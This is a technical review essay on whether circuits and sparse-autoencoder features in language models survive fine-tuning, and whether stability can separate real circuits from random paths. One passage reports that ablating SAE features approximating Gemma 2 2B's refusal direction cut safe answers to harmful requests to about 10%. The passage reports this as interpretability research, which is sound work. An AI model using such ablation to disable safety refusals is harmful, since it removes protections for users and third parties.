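Changing only the data can have a larger effect than changing the training method. Using SFT each time, Chhabra and colleagues strengthened the IOI circuit with some training sentences and made it work against the right answer with others. The two versions of SFT on refusal are a similar example, but the evidence is less direct.

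The training method can also affect circuits through the data and the size of the update. RL trains on answers that the model already tends to write, which may require smaller weight changes than imitating someone else's answers. If this is why circuits survive RL, SFT on the same answers should preserve them about as well. To test this, one could collect the high-scoring answers a model writes during RL and fine-tune another copy of the starting model on them with SFT. Comparing the two copies at the same accuracy and total weight change would show whether the training method has an effect of its own.

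Until someone runs such a test, we can't reliably tell from the training method alone how a circuit changed. DPO left the toxic neurons of GPT-2 medium in place, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO and SFT each kept seven of the eight main heads. In these experiments, training mostly changed how strongly a model used existing parts and which signals reached them.

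## Do the features that a circuit connects keep their meaning?

Attention heads mostly keep their places in a circuit through fine-tuning, but the signals between them could still change. This matters most when a circuit's nodes are features, because the explanation of the circuit then depends on what each feature responds to.

### How a circuit can keep its wiring and lose its function

A component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a direction. Suppose an early layer writes "elephant" along a direction *u* of length 1, and a later head reads along the same direction. If fine-tuning rotates the written direction by an angle *θ* while the head's weights stay the same, the signal the head reads is multiplied by cos *θ*. The head gets 96% of the original signal after a rotation of 16°, half after 60° and none after 90°. At 60°, a circuit search would probably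 still find the edge between the layer and the head, but the head might no longer attend to the right word.

After a turn of 16°, a part of the signal with 28% of the original strength lies at right angles to *u*, where other components may respond to it as if it were something else.

The direction can also stay fixed while the inputs that activate it change, as when the wheel and window detectors in the toy circuit began responding to each other's inputs. The head then receives a signal at full strength, but the signal represents the wrong feature.

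Fine-tuning sometimes changes only part of the network. Interpretability researchers in an online exchange discussed a model that recognises elephants by a combination of properties, such as grey, big and mammal. One circuit uses this combination to retrieve the fact that elephants are afraid of mice. Fine-tuning then teaches the model about Scrabble scores, and new circuits read a combination that also includes "scores highly in Scrabble". The old circuit still reads the old combination, because the fine-tuning data contain nothing about animals' fears. A tool that labelled the old combination "elephant" has no good label for the new one.

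The reply was that a precise enough tool would show two circuits reading two related but distinct features, and that an ordinary direction can split in the same way. If fine-tuning adds features that interfere with "elephant", a slight shift in its direction reduces the interference, and circuits learned afterwards will read the shifted version. Training moves the old circuit to the shifted version only if doing so lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, both circuits work, and a tool that treats the directions as one feature misses the split.

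### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Directions interfere because models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, has 1,152 dimensions, so at most 1,152 directions can be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the model can use many thousands of them as long as few are active at once.

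If "elephant" is absent but 100 other features are active with strength 1, a component that reads along the elephant direction still picks up about 0.03 × √100, or 0.3, so it needs a threshold to ignore readings of this size. Superposition also means that training one feature can strengthen others. If an update adds 1 along some direction, a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it gains 0.3. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes research that uses this effect to explain why training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere.

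A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features from the mixed activations. It approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant vector, the *d*ᵢ are a fixed dictionary of directions and *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. To compute *z*ᵢ, the SAE subtracts *b* from *x*, takes the dot product with another trained direction and adds a constant. One common version then sets the result to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold. Training minimises the error of the approximation while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the labels describe the model that supplied the activations.

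### A small change in activations and a large one in features

In the preprint *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used SAEs to compare a model before and after SFT. He fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, with 2,000 training examples for three of the tasks and 50 for tool calling. The starting model was the instruction-tuned version, so it had already been fine-tuned from the base model. He then ran the same test texts through the original and fine-tuned models and passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model.

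The table shows the cosines after training at layer 22 of 26, using an SAE with 262,144 features. The third column follows from the second if the two activations have equal length.

| Task | Cosine of activations | Difference, relative to length | Cosine of SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 28% | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 25% | 0.708 |
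| Safety (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 20% | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 22% | 0.873 |

Layer 7 changed less. After training on MultiNLI, the cosine there was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the features. (The introduction of the paper gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, without explaining the difference.)

Chopra concludes that meaning changes a lot even though the activations look stable. But a cosine of 0.96 still allows a noticeable difference. It corresponds to an angle of about 16°, and two vectors of length 1 at this angle differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28.

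A shift of this size can switch many weak features on or off. If its direction is random, it moves the activation along any one feature's direction by about 0.28/√1,152, or 0.8% of the activation's length. If 100 equally strong, perpendicular features make up the activation, each has a strength of 10% of the length, and the shift changes that strength by about a twelfth. A feature with a strength of 1% could almost vanish or nearly double. With 262,144 features in the dictionary, many are probably close to their thresholds, and a feature that rises past its threshold jumps from zero to the threshold value.

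A cosine depends mostly on the strongest features, though, so changes in weak ones may not explain a fall to 0.557. If all active features were equally strong and their number stayed the same, the cosine would equal the share that remained active, and 0.557 would mean that 44% had been replaced.

The constant *b* may explain more of the drop. Activations in language models often share a large component across texts. Suppose this component accounts for 90% of the squared length of both activations, is perpendicular to the rest, and is what the SAE subtracts. The remaining parts have a squared length of 0.1 each, but the squared difference between them is still 0.08, so their cosine is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.1), or 0.6. The subtraction alone would therefore account for most of the drop from 0.96 to 0.557, before any feature crossed a threshold. Comparing the activations after subtracting *b* would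 show how much of the drop comes from the subtraction.

### Changed meaning or a poor fit?

Chopra argues that the drop must reflect a real change in the representation, since the SAE stayed frozen. The activations did change, but they may carry the same information in slightly different directions. Suppose a dictionary contains two elephant features whose directions have a cosine of 0.96. If the activation moves from the first direction to the second, an SAE that picks the better match switches from one feature to the other. The cosine between the feature activations before and after the change then falls from 1 to 0, although both features mean "elephant". Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain such near-duplicates, but the decline also appeared with an SAE of only 16,384 features, so near-duplicates are unlikely to explain all of it.

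Chopra does not report the most useful control, which would be to add random vectors of the same length to the old model's activations and pass them through the SAE. If the cosine of the features also fell to about 0.56, we could conclude little about fine-tuning from the drop. He did push the old activations along the main directions of the observed change and count the features that switched on or off, but he compared these directions only with each other. He also does not report how well the SAE reconstructs the new activations, which would show whether it still fits.

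The table suggests that how much the features change doesn't depend only on how far the activations move. Safety training moved the activations slightly less than tool calling did, but changed the features much more. However, each task had its own test texts, and tool calling had only 13.

His result on safety is also weaker than it appears. He reports that safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, the reverse of the usual pattern. But his method lists the ten most disrupted features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these totals show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

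A linear correction could help to distinguish features whose directions have moved from features whose meaning has changed. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAEs between models of different sizes with affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant. One could use ordinary text to fit such a map from the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's, then apply the original SAE to the mapped activations. If the features matched again, fine-tuning had mostly moved their directions, but if they still differed, some features probably responded to different inputs.

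### SAEs that transfer

The main result of *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) was that SAEs usually still work after chat fine-tuning, although Chopra cites the paper as evidence that they are fragile. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of each base and chat model. They then replaced the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

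In Mistral-7B, the chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's SAE and to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. The base SAE therefore kept almost everything the model needed for prediction, although it explained less of the variance (61% versus 69%) and used more features per token (126 versus 101). The results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

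There were two exceptions. In the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, which Kissane and colleagues attribute to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. The SAEs also failed on a few tokens with very large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. The researchers left these tokens, less than 1% of the total, out of the main results. Training Mistral's base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this problem, far fewer than the 800 million used to train a new SAE.

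*Gemma Scope* (2024) found that base SAEs also transfer in a later version of Gemma, and suggested that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few new ones. Researchers already rely on this transfer. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o to interpret fine-tuned versions. Base SAEs can fit less well for behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs to reconstruct the direction that controls refusal in a Gemma chat model. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original direction when the SAE came from the base model, and 0.98 after the SAE was trained further on chats.

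These results are compatible with Chopra's, because an SAE can still reconstruct an activation well when the features it uses have changed. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured both reconstruction and changes in features in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For the base SAEs, switching from ordinary text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2–3%.

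Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. The Jaccard index of the active features was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the models shared 18–67% of their active features if both had the same number. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones. But they selected the tokens whose activations had changed most, by at least 45% of their length, and didn't compare the overlap with that after a random shift, so the overlap alone is open to the same doubt as Chopra's result.

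Their case study on refusal gives better evidence. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time. When they instead picked the features by their activity in the base model, only 5 of the 64 were the same. Removing this second combination left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

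So the chat model refuses partly through directions that were already in the base model's dictionary but responded differently to harmful requests there. This is the second kind of change, in which a direction remains but different inputs activate it. The prompt format may account for some of the difference, because the chat model was given its usual chat format and the base model was given plain text.

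### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids forcing one model's dictionary onto the other by training on both models at once. For each input *x*, it computes a single strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) for every feature *j*, but it learns two directions for the feature:

base activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ(chat) + constant

If the two directions are long and point the same way, both models have the feature. If they are long but point different ways, the crosscoder has detected a rotation. If the base model's direction has a length near zero, the feature appears to be new, and researchers have treated such features as products of fine-tuning.

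Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features weren't new. The original crosscoder keeps strengths low with a penalty proportional to *f*ⱼ times the summed lengths of the two directions. This penalty can hide a feature of the base model in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. With *f*ⱼ fixed at 1, training sets the length *b* of the crosscoder's base direction to minimise (0.1 − *b*)² + *λb*, where *λ* is the size of the penalty. The minimum is at *b* = 0.1 − *λ*/2, which reaches zero when *λ* = 0.2. The same penalty shortens the chat direction only from 1 to 0.9, so a feature that fine-tuning made ten times stronger looks entirely new.

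In the second case, the crosscoder learns the feature twice. One shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has the same penalty as two separate features, one for each model, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

They checked for both errors by measuring how much of each "new" feature was present in the base model. For each feature, they computed the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied this test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed, so they could tell the two errors apart. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features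 that the original crosscoder labelled as specific to the chat model failed the test.

Another version, BatchTopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. Most of its chat-specific features passed, including one for questions about the model's own emotions and another for false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the half of the candidates that BatchTopK rated most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the start of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%.

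Even this crosscoder can't show whether features keep their meaning. The researchers say it can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that became active on different inputs, because it uses the same strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) for both models. If the "elephant" feature starts to respond to mammoths in the chat model only, the crosscoder has to represent the new behaviour with another feature. The refusal features that Galichin and colleagues found could therefore appear as new features in a crosscoder.

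Crosscoders also have trouble when fine-tuning changes a model only a little. The preprint *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss that favours directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. In tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the resulting crosscoder found directions that caused the new behaviours, such as repeating invented facts.

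### Tracing circuits of features

SAEs and crosscoders describe what a model represents at one point, but a circuit also includes the connections between features. Transcoders are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature affects another. The resulting attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output and how they connect.

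Such graphs are difficult to compare before and after fine-tuning if each model has its own dictionary of features. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies reasoning models, calls a direct comparison of features infeasible for this reason. It instead sums the importance of the features in each attention or MLP block, but these sums don't show whether any one feature kept its role.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a preprint, solved part of the problem by modelling only the difference. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on another model's long chains of reasoning. In every layer, they kept the original MLP and trained a sparse adapter *T* so that

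MLP_old(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ MLP_new(*x*)

Each of the adapter's 229,000 features therefore represents something that fine-tuning changed. The researchers built an attribution graph for a case where the model had just solved a problem correctly and then wrote "Wait". The main causes of "Wait" were adapter features that promote words like it. These features were activated by a few other adapter features that respond to the prompt's formatting, and otherwise mostly by signals that passed through the original MLPs. No feature in the graph seemed to check the answer.

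Removing the two groups of features, 5,623 in all, reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Adding only these features to a model with the old MLPs raised the frequency from almost zero to 8.2. So the new circuit seems to rely on old representations, as the elephant example would suggest. But the graph treats the old computation as a background through which signals pass, so it can't show whether any old circuit still works. The adapter model also used the fine-tuned attention heads throughout, which may have changed those signals.

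*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) comes closest to tracing the same features across a weight change. It uses a frozen transcoder trained on Gemma 2 2B to build attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after editing a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edit directly changes the weights of a few MLP layers, so this is not fine-tuning.

Many of the changed features made sense given the edit. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a feature that responds to phrases like "Louvre Museum in Paris" dropped out of the graph, and one that responds to "in Rome, Italy" appeared. In the unedited model, switching on the top 5% of the newly active features raised the new answer's score more than switching on the same number of features chosen for their influence in the edited model's graph. The newly active features therefore had much the same effect in both models.

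But the dictionary fitted the edited model less well. The replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence runs through features rather than error terms, fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on related ones. Across 500 edits, about 27% of the features in the old graphs disappeared, and 94% of those in the new graphs had not been active before. The new graphs must therefore have been several times larger, which suggests the transcoder used many extra features to describe activations it no longer fitted. The base SAE that failed on Gemma also used far more features than usual.

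To estimate how much features move for reasons other than the edited fact, Friedman and Song used control prompts about related facts they hadn't edited, such as the location of another Paris landmark. When they counted only features that moved more than 99% of the features on the control prompts did, the shares fell to 3% for disappearing features and 14% for new ones. A study of fine-tuning would need a similar control, probably a stricter one, because fine-tuning changes the whole network.

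*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) avoids the dictionary problem by tracking neurons, which keep their identity as the weights change. It found that the circuit for grammatical agreement needed fewer neurons as pretraining continued, but mostly the same neurons remained important. However, the study covers pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and a neuron can stay important even if what it responds to changes.

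Studies that trace one feature-to-feature circuit through ordinary fine-tuning are hard to find, so the most direct form of the question appears to be untested. With existing tools, one could use a transcoder to find a circuit in a base model, fine-tune the model, and fit an affine map between the old and new activations. One could then check whether each feature still responds to the same texts and whether activating it still has the same effect on the next feature in the circuit.

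## Does stability tell a real circuit from a random path?

Most of these studies began with a circuit the researchers already trusted and checked whether it survived a weight change. One could also treat survival as a sign that a circuit is real, but experiments that compare how often real circuits and random paths survive are hard to find.

### Why the test is plausible

A circuit search compares a huge number of subgraphs on a limited set of prompts, so some may score well by coincidence, perhaps because large contributions happen to nearly cancel. Suppose a path adds 1 to the right answer's score because two of its edges contribute +10 and −9. If a weight change independently shifts each contribution by about 5%, the total typically shifts by √(0.5² + 0.45²), or about 0.67, two-thirds of the path's effect. A path that adds 1 through a single edge shifts by only about 0.05. A small weight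 change could therefore reveal the coincidence, much as testing on new data can reveal that a statistical model is overfitted.

The way networks learn also supports the test. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so the updates are noisy, and a mechanism that exists at the end of training has usually kept working through thousands of them. A mechanism that depended on exact weight values would probably have broken or been replaced by a sturdier one. Training does not select for sturdiness in a path that does no useful work.

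However, real circuits contain cancellations too, so they can also be fragile. The IOI circuit, for example, includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, so its total effect depends on a balance between opposing parts.

Researchers use this reasoning to interpret their results, even where they don't state it as a criterion. Xu (2026) comes close to stating it in a preprint, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu examined a model with 124 million parameters whose training moved from one collection of web text, FineWeb, to another, OpenWebText. To find induction heads, Xu measured how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Five of the model's 144 heads gave that token at least 50 times the attention it would get if they spread their attention evenly. After about 0.5 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the same five heads, and no others,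 met that threshold. Xu concludes that the method finds specialised structure in the model rather than statistics of one body of text.

Two random draws of five heads from 144 would match about once in 480 million tries, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the other heads may have been just as stable. The share of heads that attend mainly to the first token was 20.1% both before and after the switch, which suggests the extra training changed little anywhere. If so, survival doesn't distinguish the induction heads from the rest. Xu also notes that the continued training was short and both collections are English web text.

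### How much is survival worth?

Bayes' theorem gives the value of a successful test. The odds that a candidate circuit is real are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is a random path. After the candidate survives a weight change, these odds become

odds after = odds before × P(survives | real) / P(survives | random)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It depends on both survival rates, so a high survival rate for real circuits is not enough.

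In an invented example, a search returns 100 candidates, of which 20 are real circuits and 80 are random paths. We test each candidate with a tiny weight change and, separately, with a larger one.

| | Tiny change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Real circuits that survive | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Random paths that survive | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 14 |
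| Real circuits among the survivors | 19 of 91 (21%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Real circuits among the failures | 1 of 9 (11%) | 6 of 82 (7%) |

Almost every real circuit survives the tiny change, but surviving it barely raises the chance that a candidate is real, from 20% to 21%. The larger change breaks six real circuits, but surviving it is much better evidence that a candidate is real.

Repeating the tiny-change test would not help much. A candidate would need to pass it 49 times to reach a combined ratio of 14, even if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a path that tolerates one tiny random change will tolerate most others. A very large change is no better, since the ratio stops being useful once nearly all the real circuits fail too.

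A useful noise size in between may be hard to find. The earlier arithmetic for single edges suggests that random noise swamps incidental edges only when it is nearly as large as the weights. Noise of that size throughout a language model would probably stop it from working at all. One could instead add noise only to the weights along the path under test, which would leave the rest of the model intact.

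### What a random path has to lose

We also need to define survival for a random path. If patching a real circuit lowers the logit difference by 3.0 before fine-tuning and by 2.7 afterwards, the circuit has kept 90% of its effect. If patching a random path lowers it by 0.01 before and 0.02 after, the same calculation gives 200%, which is meaningless because the path had almost no effect to begin with. The random circuits of Prakash and colleagues had this problem, since they already failed at the task in the base model.

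A fair comparison therefore needs random paths that have a noticeable effect at the start. This requirement also excludes idle paths, which fine-tuning may leave unchanged because nothing depends on them. However, picking the paths with the largest measured effects from many random ones favors paths whose effects were overestimated by chance. For example, suppose 1,000 random paths have no effect, but each measurement has a random error of about 0.1 logits. The best path will appear to have an effect of about 0.3. On new prompts, its measured effect will fall to around zero even if the weights stay the same, so the path will appear to have failed the stability test.

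The solution is to choose the paths on one set of prompts and measure their initial effects on another. The real circuit's initial effect also needs to be measured on new prompts, because the search that found it favoured parts that happened to score well on the original ones.

### Circuits in networks without the learned mechanism

One can also run the search on a network that has no mechanism to find. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this to check their search methods in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their own algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time with activations from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if this barely changes the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in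 GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods adapted from other work. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that removes as many components as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. HISP ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The researchers ran all three methods on an induction task, in a small trained transformer and in reset networks, which no longer contained the trained network's mechanism.

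Every method reached a much lower KL divergence in the trained network than in the reset networks, so they all respond to something that training created. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress in the reset networks when they replaced removed activations with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress with corrupted activations too. Conmy and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

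They didn't then change the weights of the reset networks. Doing so would measure the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, which is how often a search produces a stable "circuit" where there is no learned mechanism.

Subnetwork Probing can make progress in a reset network because choosing which parts to keep is itself a kind of training. Even 1,000 weights allow about 10³⁰¹ selections. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues left the weights of a large image classifier at their random starting values and trained only the choice of which weights to keep. The resulting subnetwork classified photographs about as well as ResNet-34, a network with trained weights that is smaller than the full classifier.

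This subnetwork was deliberately selected, but the original network didn't learn it. It works in isolation, so it may well tolerate small weight changes. But the full random network didn't use it to classify anything, because the effects of the other weights outweighed its own. Stability could therefore show that a subgraph works in isolation, but only ablating it in the full model would show that the model relies on it.

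Features have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Automated scores of how interpretable the features were did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

Even a random transformer passes on information about its input words, which may be why some of its features respond to particular words. A feature that responds to "elephant" in a random network would probably still do so after a small weight change, because the response comes mostly from the input. A clear and stable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to a learned mechanism.

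### Random subgraphs of the same model

Shi and colleagues used random circuits, built from random walks through the model, to test six published circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. The others are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for completing Python documentation in smaller transformers.

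For each published circuit, the researchers drew 100 random circuits of a given size and counted how many were less faithful than the published one. A published circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100 to give 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits of that size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

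A random circuit with 90% of the edges can do worse than a much smaller one because it is likely to miss an edge the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges and the random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it includes all 20 only 12% of the time.

The results were less clear when the researchers removed circuits instead. Removing a published circuit did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model, but not always more than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model, which can include parts of the published one. For IOI and Greater-Than, patching the published circuit even did more damage than patching every edge in the model.

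This last result makes sense given how patching works. If every edge carries activations from the corrupted prompt, the model gives its normal answer to that prompt, but if only some edges do, the model processes a mixture of activations from two prompts, which may disrupt its output more. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

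In another test, they added a random path to a published circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the circuit's score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than to see how much the score changes when the removed edge presumably has no role. An edge of the published circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing one of the added edges does.

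By this standard, the Greater-Than and IOI circuits both contain unnecessary edges. The researchers could remove about half the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Part of a published circuit may therefore be no better than a random path. Edges that disappear after fine-tuning may never have mattered, so a stability test should give more weight to edges with larger effects.

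### Circuits that would pass for the wrong reason

A random subgraph is a weak control, because even a circuit made only of general-purpose parts would outperform it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore used a harder control, the circuit for another task.

The preprint covers five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of science questions. The researchers selected the top 10% of heads and MLP layers for each example, then built each task's circuit from those selected in at least half of the examples. On most tasks, ablating the circuit did much more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers.

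With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, which is also a fast way to estimate the effects of patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The differences were much larger for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads gave about 76% of its attention to the first token regardless of the task. Fine-tuning is likely to preserve components like these as long as the model can still write sensible text, so an "addition circuit" made largely of them would probably pass a stability test.

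One could exclude the parts that circuits share and test only the rest. For most tasks in this study, though, the remaining parts weren't specific to the task either. The exception was addition, where ablating the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. These parts would be better to test for stability than the whole circuit.

Features can also pass a stability test without being part of the mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary between examples. The template features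 could easily survive fine-tuning, and someone might mistake them for the mechanism.

### Real circuits that would fail

A real circuit can also fail the test. Chhabra and colleagues made the IOI circuit work against the right answer by training on sentences with wrong answers. The circuit was real before this training, and its later failure shows only that training on the new data no longer favored its original behavior.

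Backup components can also make stability tests misleading. Suppose that removing a circuit lowers the task score by 3 logits before fine-tuning, but by only 0.5 afterward because fine-tuning strengthened some backup heads. By the removal test, the circuit has lost most of its effect, even if it still does the whole task when run alone. If a backup head takes over completely, the old circuit fails both tests, although the model may still use the same algorithm.

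*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a case that could look like such a failure. The researchers followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining, which ended with an annealing stage of about 51 billion tokens of selected text and a falling learning rate. At each checkpoint they measured the necessity of the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

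For one version of the IOI circuit, necessity was between 50% and 70% from early in training until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after annealing. Annealing is late pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The researchers also searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint, so the result doesn't show that a fixed circuit stopped working.

The fall in necessity doesn't show that the earlier circuit was false either, because necessity depends on the random set as much as on the circuit. Suppose normal accuracy is 100% and removing the circuit lowers it to 20%. If removing a random set lowers accuracy to 80%, necessity is 60%. If the model later becomes more sensitive and removing the random set lowers accuracy to 30%, necessity drops to 10%, even though removing the circuit still lowers accuracy to 20%.

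Something similar could happen in OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP layers. On the colour task after annealing, removing random components lowered accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%. The researchers attribute this sensitivity to the model's small number of components. We would need to see the two accuracies separately to know which one caused the fall on IOI.

### One random set is not enough

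Xu shows how much the result can depend on the random set drawn. In Pythia 1B, 11 heads met a loose criterion for induction heads. As a control, Xu ablated 11 random heads, with the same number in each layer as the original 11. Accuracy on an artificial induction task rose from 4.05% to 36.05%, although one would expect removing heads to lower it or leave it unchanged.

Xu then drew eight more random sets for this model and for two others:

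| Model | Accuracy without ablation | Original random set | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, one random set would have been enough. In Pythia 1B, the original set was an extreme case, and Xu couldn't find out why it raised accuracy so much. Someone who tested one random set before fine-tuning and another afterwards could see accuracy fall from 36% to 8% even if the training had no effect.

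Random sets can also contain parts of the real mechanism. In OLMoE, ablating four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, and ablating four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. Xu attributes the second drop to the many other heads in these layers that have related roles.

Excluding the known circuit from the random draws doesn't fully solve this. Xu trained a small model six times from different random seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one model, the method identified four heads in the last two layers, and ablating them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. But ablating four first-layer heads that the method had identified only in another model lowered it to 25%. A random draw could have included those first-layer heads, and the path would then have behaved like a real circuit.

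### A test that could separate them

These controls use random weights, random subgraphs or circuits for other tasks, but they don't measure how random paths respond to later weight changes. One could combine them into a direct test:

1. **Fix the circuit.** Find the circuit in the base model and keep its list of nodes and edges fixed. Use new prompts for all later measurements.
2. **Draw the random paths.** Draw at least 1,000 random paths with the same number of heads, MLP layers and edges in each layer. Use separate prompts to select those with a noticeable initial effect, and match them to the circuit's effect as closely as possible. As harder controls, add circuits for other tasks and subgraphs that the same search finds in a reset network.
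3. **Change the weights by different amounts.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on data that need the behaviour and another on unrelated data. For a weight matrix *W* and its update *D*, use *W* + *cD* with *c* equal to 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.
4. **Change the direction too.** Repeat step 3 with the entries of *D* in random order. This keeps the size of the update exactly the same but removes most of its alignment with particular features. Use several random orders.
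5. **Measure the retained effect.** Patch each path before and after the change, and divide the second effect on the logit difference by the first. Also run the path alone, in case backup components hide its loss.
6. **Compare the survival rates.** Choose a threshold in advance, such as keeping half of the initial effect, and compute the likelihood ratio for each size and direction.

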